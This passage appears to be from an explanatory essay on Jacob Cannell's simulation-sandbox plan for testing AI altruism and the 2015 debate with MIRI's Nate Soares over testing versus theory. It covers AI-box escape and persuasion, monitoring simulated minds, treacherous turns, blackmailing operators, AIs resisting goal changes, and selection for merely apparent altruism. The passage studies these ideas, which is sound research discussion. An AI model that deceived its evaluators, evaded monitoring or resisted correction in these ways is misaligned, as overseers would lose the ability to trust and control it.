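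Cannell wanted the inhabitants to do useful research, for instance on faster computers and on uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). They would therefore need a good deal of modern science, but inhabitants who study computers may start to wonder about their own world. To counter this, Cannell proposed falsifying some facts. Inhabitants of one world would study brains, and their computers would lag far behind. Another world's inhabitants would study computers, but brains would seem far more powerful to them than they are, so AI would seem far off. He admitted that too many false facts would make the inhabitants less useful for this research. The operators would eventually promote the best and most ethical inhabitants, and finally end the illusion.

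LessWrong's readers voted the post down. One compared the plan to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant, manipulative adult. Another assumed that the AI would persuade its makers to let it out. Many readers thought this likely because of Yudkowsky's AI-box role-play, in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays its guard. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, and the guard released him both times. Cannell objected that the AI in the role-play already knows that it is confined and that there is somebody to persuade. He thought that confining an AI that has never heard of its makers was a fundamentally different problem.

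Cannell made a similar reply about the flickering stars in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*. He argued that if information enters a world only once, while people are building it, the inhabitants never receive a message to decode. But he also wanted operators to steer the inhabitants through dreams, small changes to the world and characters the operators controlled, which would break that condition by sending in more information. An attentive inhabitant could learn from these interventions that somebody wanted something.

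### The 2022 version

After an exchange with MIRI's readers and staff in 2015, Cannell returned to the idea in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), better known as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. In this version, the inhabitants of the simulation sandbox, or simbox, no longer do research on computers or AI. The developers use the simbox to find out which designs for a mind produce altruists.

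Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, describes the procedure in *Blog post review* (2022). The AI grows up in a toy world among other intelligent agents, and the developers judge from the record of the run whether it helped the other agents or tried to conquer them. The developers then raise new copies in more and more sophisticated worlds. Once a design does well in all of these worlds, they train a final version in the real world and release it.

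Cannell would keep modern knowledge from an AI mainly by choosing the setting of its simulated world. He explained to a reader that an unrestricted AI might spend about five years learning to see and move, then learn language and go on the internet. A restricted AI would develop in the same way, but in a much earlier historical period or in a fantasy world with its own history, books and system of magic. Developers would have to remove modern knowledge and anything else out of character for that world, but they wouldn't have to keep out all information, since that would make a simulation impossible.

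This requires an AI that starts with no knowledge of the real world. Cannell told the same reader to forget language models. He expected human-level AI to come from agents with brain-like designs, trained in increasingly complex games, an approach he associated with DeepMind. Developers train such agents in simulated worlds anyway. But companies have since built their leading systems on language models, which are trained on text about computers, simulations and safety tests before they enter any virtual environment. To raise one of those systems in a simbox, a developer would have to discard its training and start again.

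Cannell hopes to produce altruism in roughly the way he thinks people acquire it. A child who grows up among others learns to predict what they want. In an AI, developers could then turn those predictions into goals. If Ûᵢ(s) is the AI's own estimate of how much person i would value an outcome s, its new goal is to maximise

U(s) = Σ wᵢ Ûᵢ(s),

where the weights wᵢ set how much each person counts. The "empowerment" of the title is an alternative goal, which is to increase other people's ability to influence their own future, because that helps with almost anything they might want. McCluskey doubts that the substitution would be so easy. Developers would have to find the estimates inside the AI and replace a goal that may not be stored in any convenient place, and an AI that had already grown capable might resist the change.

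Cannell gives up a restriction that Chalmers thought essential, that an AI should learn as little as possible about human psychology. An AI has to understand other people to adopt their values, and neighbours realistic enough to teach it kindness also teach it how to lie to people and win them over. A simbox keeps the AI ignorant of modern technology and of its makers, and its safety depends on the AI never finding out that its makers exist, because it could then try to deceive them.

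### An example: a valley with a magic stone

A simple simbox might contain a river valley with two villages of 150 people each and roughly the technology of the early Middle Ages. The AI grows up in the upper village as the miller's child. It learns to speak from its family and to read from a shelf of books that the designers wrote about the valley's history. When it comes of age, it inherits a stone that can stop the river. McCluskey explains that magic is useful here because it can give the AI the kind of power that a dangerous technology would, without giving it the idea that machines might simulate a world.

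The developers then stage a drought, in which the AI can share the water, sell it, or close the river until the lower village obeys. They repeat the drought many times with different details. Sometimes the lower villagers have insulted the miller, and sometimes nobody would ever discover who had stopped the river. The developers measure how much water the AI gives up at its own expense, whether it treats strangers as well as its neighbours, and whether it uses the stone to rule.

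The designers would have to leave a great deal out of this valley:

- Computers, of course, and also calculating machines, looms that follow stored patterns, and any book that explains how to reduce reasoning to rules.
- The science of brains and learning machines, which might lead the AI to ask what it is made of.
- Real history and real literature, novels included. A novel about office life would tell the AI a lot about the kind of people who might be watching it.
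- Stories in which the world is a dream, a stage or a test.
- The habits of game designers, such as hidden jokes, invisible walls and villagers who share a face. Even a valley exactly 4,096 paces wide would be a mistake, since 4,096 is a power of two and points to a machine that counts in binary.
- Much of the English language. "Sandwich" comes from the title of an English earl, and a valley that never had earls cannot explain the word.

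McCluskey quotes Cannell as saying that the larger challenge is to avoid religions with a final judgement. An AI that believed a hidden judge was watching might share its water to earn a reward, so the developers would learn little about its altruism. In 2010, Cannell had considered using heaven and hell to motivate the inhabitants, which would ruin this test. McCluskey thinks Cannell worries too much about this, partly because a simbox would probably be too small for such a religion to develop.

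### Whether the inhabitants would find out

Cannell's best argument that they would not uses Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Imagine AIXI, the ideal agent built on it, living inside the video game Pac-Man. One hypothesis consists of the rules of the game. A rival adds a physical universe in which apes evolve into people, who invent computers and then Pac-Man. If the addition takes m more bits and both hypotheses predict every frame equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays at

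2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ / 2⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ᵐ

for as long as the game lasts. If m is only 100, the rival's odds are worse than one in 10³⁰, and greater intelligence cannot improve them, because nothing on the screen bears on the question.

This is correct for Pac-Man, but a valley with two villages is far more complicated. It contains thousands of arbitrary details, and a hypothesis that includes a designer might explain them more briefly than a list would. One of Cannell's first critics made this objection in 2010, arguing that a world with no apparent maker must grow out of something very simple, because anything more complicated "screams" that somebody designed it. The critic doubted that it would be feasible to run such a world from its beginning up to a civilisation, and thought its inhabitants would notice traces of any shortcut. Cannell answered that known physics already provides the simple starting point,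 and that the simulation need cover only the last few generations. But a world that starts a few generations ago needs an invented past, with ruins, fossils and family resemblances that are all consistent with one another.

Other critics expected the inhabitants to build instruments that could reveal the simulation. A player accepts the edge of a video game's map because they know it is a game, but a curious inhabitant who believed the world was real would keep investigating. Each restriction the operators added would also make the world look more artificial. Cannell replied that a simulation has to compute only what somebody observes. An eye takes in a limited amount of detail per second whether it looks at a field or through a microscope, and eyes that developed inside the simulation would be tuned to its images. He also argued that human brains produce convincing worlds in dreams, so a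 convincing world should need no more computing power than a mind does. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people reason badly while they dream, and alert inhabitants who studied the same world for decades might well notice flaws that a dreamer would miss.

Cannell also accepts the simulation argument, which holds that we are probably living in a simulation, but he doubts that our universe contains enough information to reveal much about what lies outside it. This complicates his case, because intelligent inhabitants of a modern simulated world might use the same reasoning to conclude, correctly, that they were probably simulated. That belief would tell them little about their makers. The 2022 version hides the simulation better, since people who have never seen a computer are less likely to think of the argument.

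Nate Soares of MIRI seems to have expected an AI to be fairly sure whether it was in a simulation, for instance by checking whether the stock markets looked right or whether it could explain its own origin. McCluskey finds this far-fetched, because people can't tell real stock markets from fake ones until they have studied real ones, and humans can't fully explain their own origin yet don't conclude that they are simulated. The designers could also make an origin story for the AI part of the simulated world's magic. McCluskey suspects that LessWrong neglected simulations because Yudkowsky assumed that an AI could become god-like inside one. Such an AI might brainwash the developers through the records they use to evaluate it. Cannell answers that a simbox won't have enough computing power to support such a mind, and McCluskey agrees that intelligence has turned out to need a lot of computation.

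If an inhabitant became suspicious, the operators would have to notice in time. Cannell proposed turning every inner monologue into searchable text so that one person could monitor a large population. A commenter advised against relying on human observers and wanted the simulation to freeze automatically at signs of suspicion. Both plans work only if people can read the inhabitants' thoughts. McCluskey is not sure that the monologues would translate easily into English, and suspects that translation would be harder to arrange if the operators kept nearly all human literature out of the simulated world for security.

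### What good behaviour in a simbox would show

Developers learn the least about how an AI would behave in our world from the safest simulated worlds. McCluskey thinks a small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but testing how the AI treats outsiders requires a larger society. Similarly, an AI in a valley with few resources may seem modest only because it has nothing to be ambitious about. If the world seems to have enough material for a planet-sized machine, the AI may try to build one. The simulation can't supply that much material, so the AI may realise that its world is simulated. McCluskey guesses that developers would program the simulation to shut down at that point.

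McCluskey also puts the chance at less than 1 per cent that the simbox would stop an AI from improving itself very rapidly when the same AI would do so outside. That estimate is an intuition, and he says the question deserves more thought if anyone builds a simbox.

Developers could also breed AI systems that merely look altruistic. Human altruism includes a desire to be seen as good, and McCluskey expects an AI that learned altruism as people do to have some of that desire. Selecting among designs could strengthen it. If developers keep the best of 1,000 designs after a round of tests, their choice carries about ten bits of information about what impresses them, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Over many rounds, the designs could come to suit the testers' taste even though no inhabitant of the simulated world knew that the testers existed. A more pessimistic LessWrong reader, discussing Chalmers's talk,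 argued that a test might show that a machine's values are wrong but could never show that they are right, because people do not know exactly what their own values are.

The release is also untested. Cannell speaks of agents "graduating" to reality, but says he mainly means their designs. If developers train a new copy of a successful design in the real world, it will know about computers, money and its makers, unlike the copies that passed the tests. If developers instead release an individual from the valley, it will learn that its family and whole past were part of an experiment. Developers cannot test its reaction in a simbox unless they stage a false release into a second simulation, which they would have to make far more like the modern world.

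### The cost of running the worlds

A reader of the 2022 post argued that the training data would be the main expense. A language model can learn from existing human text, but a simbox excludes nearly all of it, so a society of simulated agents might have to produce a replacement. Cannell replied that the AI needs only a lifetime of experience, and he expected about twenty years to be enough. He thought developers could compress this about a hundredfold, to about ten weeks, by running many copies in parallel and pooling what they learn. As evidence he cited VPT, an OpenAI system that learned to play Minecraft at an expert level from the equivalent of about ten years of play. But VPT learned largely from online videos of human players, which a simbox would exclude.

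Cannell also argued that the safety precaution itself would add little training. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design and do them all in simboxes, they need only one more, for the version they release. With fifty runs, that is 2 per cent extra. The calculation assumes that an AI develops as well in a medieval or fantasy world as in a modern one. He defended this assumption by pointing out that human brains have hardly changed in a few thousand years.

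McCluskey worries more about the other agents in the simulation. Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. McCluskey sees a conflict between that sharing and the need to test many different sets of instincts. Evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the inborn tendencies that lead people to learn altruism, and finding a substitute by trial and error could take very many simboxes. Sharing would also weaken the test if the villages were made up of these agents, because an AI might be kind to near-copies of itself but not to strangers.

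A commenter on the review doubted that cheap computing would help. The test is useful only if the neighbours are intelligent and human-like, and the commenter believed nobody could make such neighbours without first uploading real people. McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI inside a simbox if they made that their top priority. But he expects the approach to fail by default, either because it costs too much to compete with other ways of building AI or because developers release their systems after too little testing.

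### Deceiving minds

In 2010 a reader asked Cannell whether he realised he was proposing to put a whole civilisation in a jar for economic gain. Cannell answered that he had not considered the moral implications and that they were complex. He added that people might one day choose to live in virtual worlds themselves, and that nobody currently objected to creating simple simulated worlds for amusement, though he accepted that this attitude would eventually have to change. The comparison with people who choose virtual worlds is a poor defence, because those people would know they were in one.

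The 2022 version makes the problem worse in one respect. A test of altruism requires somebody who needs help, so the designers have to arrange droughts, illnesses and quarrels. They could reduce the suffering by making the villagers as simple as video game characters, but then the test would be less realistic. Villagers with minds like ours would make the test better, but they would suffer as much in a simulated drought as they would in a real one.

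The designers also cannot simply switch off a simulated world that has served its purpose. Chalmers writes that doing so would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants are conscious. He suggests slowing the simulation down while the designers work on other systems. At a thousandth of normal speed, less than nine hours would pass in the simulation for each year outside it. The inhabitants would notice nothing, but somebody would have to keep the computer running indefinitely.

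## How MIRI saw machine learning, and the 2015 dispute over controlling knowledge

In the summer of 2015, between his two proposals for simulated worlds, Jacob Cannell argued about AI safety with other readers of LessWrong and with Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director. Cannell claimed that developers could safely test powerful learning systems as long as they controlled what the systems knew. MIRI was looking for a mathematical theory of intelligent machines and did not think testing would be enough. Cannell and MIRI also disagreed about machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cannell expected neural networks, a machine learning method, to lead to human-level AI, but MIRI's writers had distrusted them for years.

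### Early doubts about neural networks

Yudkowsky's main complaint about neural networks in 2008 was that nobody understood how they reached their answers. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a blog post from that December, he recalled meeting a man who praised neural networks for solving problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't be what makes a network work. In another post from the same period, he argued that resemblance to the brain was a weak reason to expect a design to succeed, because an imitation may copy the wrong features.

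His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom co-edited, includes a story about tanks. Army researchers train a network on photographs of forests, some with camouflaged tanks and some without, until it can sort photographs it was not trained on. When the army tries it, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but networks commonly pass their makers' tests by learning something the makers did not intend.

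MIRI still thought machine learning could succeed. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director before Soares, says that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI is probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms. He compares safe AI to autopilot software, because engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a different architecture from engineers who just want to solve a problem with little effort. MIRI therefore worked on a kind of AI that its director expected to take longer to build.

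Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the institute's first technical agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* at the end of 2014. They asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They also asked how a system could learn human values and let people correct it. They treated all of these as mathematical problems, and none depended on neural networks.

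### Soares's case for theory

Soares defended this choice in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay MIRI published in July 2015, when it had only three researchers. He argued that much of the danger from superintelligence comes from people building systems they do not fully understand. This was already normal practice, since many researchers were making neural networks more capable without a theory of why they worked so well. He accepted that trial and error had produced many useful applications, but thought a superintelligent agent required unusually high confidence before anyone switched it on.

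His example was a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to many candidate designs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. One winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. It amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have been useless without one.

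Soares then imagined the same search on a simulated circuit board. The programmers would have included every feature they thought was relevant, but they would not have thought of radio, so their tests would never have revealed the problem. The example also applies to Cannell's simulated worlds, though Soares was not writing about them. A simulation can't show how an AI would use anything its designers left out, and the designers of a simbox leave out modern technology on purpose.

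He called testing essential but not sufficient. He thought developers also needed to understand how the AI searched for solutions and why they should expect it to find only acceptable ones.

To find out what was missing from that understanding, MIRI looked for problems that would stay unsolved even with unlimited computing power. Soares divided the open problems of AI into two classes. Problems in the first class could be solved by brute force on a big enough computer, and researchers work on making the solution practical. He put computer vision and most other AI research in this class. Problems in the second class would remain unsolved even on a computer the size of Jupiter, because nobody knows what program to write.

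He illustrated the second class with a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a simple definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The machine has to build a model of the world from its observations, predict the result of each possible plan, and pick the plan that leads to the most diamond. AIXI, the idealised agent, can do something like the first two steps. But it never examines the internal structure of its hypotheses, so it can't find the carbon atoms in a predicted future or count the diamonds.

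Soares objected to the obvious shortcut of rewarding the machine whenever a supervisor sees it make a diamond. He argued that the machine would then be pursuing the reward, and that a much less intelligent supervisor could not always direct a highly intelligent system by controlling a reward signal. A proper solution would need a model of the world with several levels, from rocks down to particles. The machine would also have to keep track of what counts as diamond when it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer with unlimited processing power.

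A solution would also help people who want to limit an AI's knowledge. If developers could find the concept of a carbon atom in a system's model of the world, they could also check whether the model contained a concept of a computer or of the developers themselves.

MIRI kept the problems produced by this method that mathematicians could start on at once, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. Soares cited chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not necessarily follow from one another. Claude Shannon described a program for perfect play in 1950, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. Soares also mentioned Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out what computers could do before any existed.

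These cases show that theory can come decades before practice, but they don't show that it has to. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of heat.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

A month before Soares's essay, Cannell published *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), a long article in which he argued against evolved modularity. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had made this view popular. They describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a task such as recognising faces or watching for predators. On this view, most of the mind's machinery is innate, and learning mainly supplies it with data.

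Cannell held that nearly all of it is learned. He defined a universal learning machine as one that starts with rough expectations about which programs are likely to be useful, a simple system of rewards, and a general procedure for learning, and gets everything else from experience. A newborn one would contain a small amount of code for learning and a large memory full of noise.

One of his arguments concerned the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about six billion bits of information, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or at least 16,000 for every bit, so genes can't list the connections individually. They could still describe elaborate machinery compactly, much as a short program can draw a complicated picture. The argument therefore limits what can be innate but doesn't rule out modules.

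In 2000 a team rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of the visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people can find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they use "visual" areas to do it. Cannell also pointed to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which had recently become the leading method on the main tests of computer vision and speech recognition, using simple learning rules and fast chips.

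Cannell's critics answered that the brain's regions are in much the same places in everyone, and that newborn calves can walk. In another thread, one critic asked why parrots are better at language than cats, which have much larger brains, if evolution had not given parrots special brain circuitry for it. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the relevant part of the brain. He then found a study reporting that neurons in the equivalent region of parrots and songbirds are two to eight times as dense as in the primate cortex. The critic accepted this, but replied that chimpanzees, with about six billion neurons in the cortex, also seem to do worse than parrots. Cannell suspected that parrots benefit from a longer childhood, and that researchers had tested too few animals to say.

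The thesis matters to knowledge limitation because it implies that the danger comes from what a mind has learned. If a newborn mind is only a learning procedure, it is harmless until someone educates it, and developers choose what to teach it. Cannell remarked that humans without culture would just be animals. He argued that a million intelligent, evil people would be dangerous with modern knowledge but hardly dangerous with only medieval knowledge. He therefore thought developers could safely test altruism in simulated worlds.

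### The argument about testing for altruism

Cannell made this case most fully in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a 2015 LessWrong thread. To steelman a view is to put it in its strongest form, and the thread asked for the most convincing arguments against worrying about AI. Soares wrote none of the replies described below, and they can't be taken as MIRI's position, although some of the commenters defended the institute.

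Cannell began by claiming that any practical human-level AI would resemble a brain, so the techniques people use to raise children safely would also work for AI. A commenter replied that there is no safe way to raise a human who can multiply their own abilities and survive without society. Ordinary people behave well partly because they depend on others for food, work and company. An AI that shared its water in a simulated village might have done so because it needed the villagers, so its good conduct would be little evidence of how it would act once it needed nobody.

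Another commenter pointed out that sociopaths exist, and Cannell answered that civilisation has survived them. He was imagining large populations of AI systems, in which a few bad individuals would not threaten humanity as long as the others kept them in check. This is also his best answer to the point about dependence, since no member of such a population could do without the rest. But the argument requires the good systems to stay at least as powerful as the bad ones, and it fails if all the systems share the same hidden fault, which is likely if they are copies of one design.

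His most persistent critic thought even humans were a poor precedent, estimating that 2 to 5 per cent of children do not turn out well however they are raised. The critic guessed that sociopaths differ from other people by only a few genes, and an AI would differ from us by much more. Cannell replied that developers could see in the simulation which designs became sociopaths and not copy them. He thought that over many rounds of selection, developers could produce minds much kinder than ordinary people and as moral as Gandhi or the Buddha.

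The critic also argued that an AI could work out that its world was simulated and find a way to blackmail the people running it. Cannell called this nonsense. He said that many people today take seriously the idea that they live in a simulation, and that the Gnostics believed something similar two thousand years ago, yet none of them has escaped. He asked whether the critic was trying to escape, and if so, how. This is a fair reply to the claim that suspicion is enough for escape. But the inhabitants of a simbox would have makers who studied them closely and planned to release the best of them, and nobody knows whether humans have such makers.

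A bigger problem comes after the test. AI systems in a simulated world without electrons can't discover electronics, however long they think, but once outside they can read a modern textbook. A million medieval minds running a thousand times as fast as ours could get through seven centuries of science in days or weeks. The learning ability that Cannell regarded as harmless would let them learn everything the test left out. Withholding knowledge therefore protects people only during the test, and after that their safety depends on whether the AI systems' altruism survives.

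Cannell thought the altruism could survive because of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. He reasoned that if values and intelligence are separate, developers can test the values of a young and limited AI before they make it more powerful. But the thesis is only that the combinations are possible, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular mind will keep its values as it becomes more intelligent. If anything, it implies that a kind AI need not stay kind when it becomes superintelligent.

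The critic's last objection was that building thousands of simulated lives and searching them for an exceptionally good person would take so long that someone with a cluster of graphics chips would build a less careful AI first. Cannell disagreed, arguing that simulated worlds were close to what the industry already did and would therefore be adopted by default. The critic was not persuaded but apologised, having decided that the plan was "less obviously silly" than it had first appeared.

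### Guarantees that survive growth

Cannell also put his proposal to Soares directly, in the comments on MIRI's essay. He asked why developers could not test for safety long before the system is superintelligent, when it is a population of a hundred childlike AIs. They could copy the safest designs, he suggested, and make them even safer as the population grew.

Soares answered this part in one line, endorsing a comment by eli_sennesh, who was not on MIRI's staff. eli_sennesh had also agreed with Cannell that MIRI's essay reflected an old-fashioned view of computer science. LessWrong's copy of the essay now lists one of eli_sennesh's later replies as anonymous, but Soares and Cannell both use the name in their replies.

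Soares endorsed the reply that Cannell's tests would require a way to state safety properties so that a guarantee obtained for a small system still holds when the system gets more resources. As an example, eli_sennesh imagined a design that becomes less certain about its own values as its mind grows, and so acts more cautiously until people train it further. A theorem would describe how quickly its confidence falls, but nobody in the thread had such a theorem.

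eli_sennesh had in mind the guarantees of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", a mathematical theory of how much data a learner needs. It can be applied to Cannell's plan. Suppose that developers put N designs through m randomly chosen tests and keep one that passes them all. A design that misbehaves in more than a share ε of situations passes any one test with probability less than 1 − ε. It passes all m tests with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such design gets through is therefore less than N × e^(−εm), and to keep that chance below δ the developers need

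m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 designs, a tolerated failure rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, this comes to (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 990 tests. If the developers will tolerate only one failure in a million situations, they need about ten million tests, which a simulation could conceivably provide.

The formula assumes, however, that the tests are a random sample of the situations the AI will face in use, and medieval villages do not represent the modern world. It also assumes that the AI in use is the same one that passed, but an AI with a thousand times the memory may not behave like the smaller version. More tests of the smaller version in the village would not help with either problem. Another commenter added that standard PAC theory covers only learning from labelled examples and leaves out how learning unfolds over time. eli_sennesh accepted that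 extending the theory to complicated systems was an open research problem but saw no proof that it was impossible.

Cannell doubted that strong guarantees were possible, and asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations. He preferred to treat safety as a trait that varies across a population and that developers can improve by choosing the more altruistic agents. They could measure how altruism changed as they increased the agents' number, speed and knowledge. He thought the systems would be too complicated to develop a good theory of without a lot of experimental data.

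This would work well if altruism changed gradually. It would fail against what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak because it intends to act differently once strong. A commenter raised this possibility and thought virtual reality could help but was far from a complete solution. Cannell's answer, from the other thread, was again that the inhabitants would not know they were in a simulation.

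### The argument about theory

Soares replied at greater length to Cannell's charge that MIRI was obsessed with exact mathematical solutions. Cannell had compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and engineers judge a technique by trying it. Soares answered that MIRI had no illusions about finding exact solutions, and that he would be astonished if a method of building models of the world didn't rely heavily on statistics.

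They also disagreed about assuming unlimited computing power. Cannell thought the assumption might make the problem harder, because a machine with endless power would extrapolate its model of the world so far into the future that nobody could say which of the many possibilities were good. A child, by contrast, starts with a small model of the world and simple values, and the two grow together. Soares replied that anybody with too much computing power can decline to use it. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because the assumption might still lead researchers to work on the wrong questions. The puzzle about diamonds and protons seems to arise for a machine with one true model of the world. A practical mind would switch between several rough models, and the puzzle would become how to keep them connected, which machine learning researchers would probably have to solve anyway.

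Soares's main example from the history of AI was the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from long lists of handwritten rules. Their programmers could have claimed that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent probabilities in networks of causes and effects, and replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Soares believed that AI still lacked several such tools. Cannell recalled that Pearl's methods had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while handwritten rules dominated most others for decades. He said neural networks were only now replacing those rules in much of AI, and he believed that most robots still ran on them.

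Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine that builds models of the world at several levels. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the method step by step. He wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to say that it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time, and that nobody knew how it worked. Cannell instead predicted that programmers would use networks much like the brain but would know in considerable detail what the circuits were doing.

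### Whether MIRI's view came from its picture of the brain

Cannell attributed MIRI's lack of interest in neural networks to its view of the brain. In his account, people's expectations about AI depend on whether they think the brain's methods are simple or complicated, and whether they think the brain is efficient. Yudkowsky and MIRI thought it was complicated and inefficient, so they saw little to learn from it. They turned to pure mathematics, and expected AI to be nothing like a human mind and to overtake people suddenly. The economist Robin Hanson thought the brain was complicated but efficient, so he expected people to copy brains into computers before understanding how they work. Cannell thought the brain was simple and efficient, and concluded that AI would have to be like it.

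The question of efficiency is partly one of physics. Yudkowsky had written that a brain ought to be able to run a million times faster without anyone having to shrink or cool it, because each signal at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses about a million times the minimum energy for handling one bit. Cannell estimated that the brain runs on about 10 watts and handles 10¹⁴ such signals per second, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. The theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But he argued that a quick and reliable signal needs about a hundred times that, and that it has to travel about a millimetre, which is a million steps the size of a molecule. Multiplying these gives

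3 × 10⁻²¹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

about three times what the brain uses, which is close for so rough an estimate. If the brain really is near the physical limit, an AI can't suddenly become a million times faster on the same power, and developers would have time to test systems of roughly human ability. His critic asked what would stop somebody from building an AI the size of a refrigerator that used as much electricity as a city block. Nothing did, and companies have since built data centres far larger than that.

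Cannell's explanation fits Yudkowsky better than it fits MIRI's research. The founding essays of LessWrong draw on Cosmides and Tooby, and the belief that brains are inefficient helps explain why Yudkowsky expected such a sudden takeover. But Soares hardly mentions how the brain works when he makes his case. The circuit that turned into a radio is a warning about any powerful search whose results people do not understand, and that includes a simple, brain-like learning procedure. Soares also wrote that MIRI made no strong claims about how quickly AI would reach superintelligence. And Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that machine learning was probably the fastest route, which he would not have said if he thought neural networks were a dead end.

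Cannell's view of the brain also doesn't imply that AI will be safe. He agreed that a universal learning machine whose initial rewards were too simple would probably become something like a sociopath. Someone could accept everything he believed about the cortex and still want a theory of what those rewards should be.

### MIRI's later changes of direction

MIRI moved closer to machine learning in 2016 with a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It addressed the possibility that advanced AI would resemble the systems of the time. One of its eight topics was how a learner could detect ambiguity in its training data, such as whether it was meant to identify tanks or clouds, and check with a person.

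Outsiders had meanwhile raised doubts about MIRI's theoretical work. Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three MIRI papers before deciding on a grant. It funded MIRI in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about the research. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, welcomed the reviews as a valuable record of what experts thought.

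By the middle of 2017 most of the people behind the second agenda had left or were about to go on leave, and MIRI largely set it aside. In November 2018 Soares announced new research directions. One was to look for entirely new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. Soares was still worried about systems that nobody understands, but MIRI was now trying to replace the technology as well as explain it. MIRI would keep most of the results secret by default, because it feared that they might also help people build more capable AI.

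At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this work had largely failed, meaning Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Neural networks had improved much faster than the alternatives. Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the largest models. MIRI made policy and communication its priorities in January 2024, explaining that research on how to give AI good goals was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI still regarded neural networks as too opaque to trust, but it no longer expected to have a better alternative ready before they became dangerous.

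### What deep learning bore out

Cannell was right about the most important technical question. Simple learning rules, large networks and a lot of data produced systems with broad abilities, without first requiring a new theory on the scale of Pearl's. Most of his opponents did not expect this. His critic in the other thread had written that nobody thought the remaining problems were just a matter of larger networks. eli_sennesh had never heard of anyone who sincerely believed that superintelligence built from deep neural networks was imminent, apart from one badly informed person on Reddit and some journalists. In 2025, a reader who found that comment beneath MIRI's essay called it deeply ironic.

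Cannell wrongly expected developers to understand their networks in detail. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts and circuits inside a language model, but they can't explain most of what it does. A programmer today would have to give something close to the answer Soares had wondered about, a big neural net that somebody trained for a long time. Soares didn't expect that answer either, but it describes the situation he warned against in his essay. The most accurate forecast in the thread came from a commenter who told Cannell that people understood the learning methods fairly well, but understood the solutions networks find much less.

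The dispute over the brain is harder to settle. *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary note, claims that progress in AI has validated Cannell's article. The note comes from Vast, the company he founded and runs, which has an interest in saying so. The success of artificial networks is also only indirect evidence about real brains, and language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. Children may learn more efficiently, as Cannell could argue, or they may start with some of the innate machinery he denied.

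Cannell's proposal for controlling knowledge fared worst. The industry trained its models on the internet rather than in simulated worlds, because the internet was cheaper and worked better, much as his critic had predicted. He therefore could not have used his method to test the systems that best support his view of learning. In 2022 he told a reader that training a language model on the internet was not dangerous in itself but set a worrying precedent. Several projects were already giving such models control of computers with full access to the web, and he thought there might be trouble if that approach reached human-level AI before the safer one did.

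## Question-answering systems and learners stripped of knowledge

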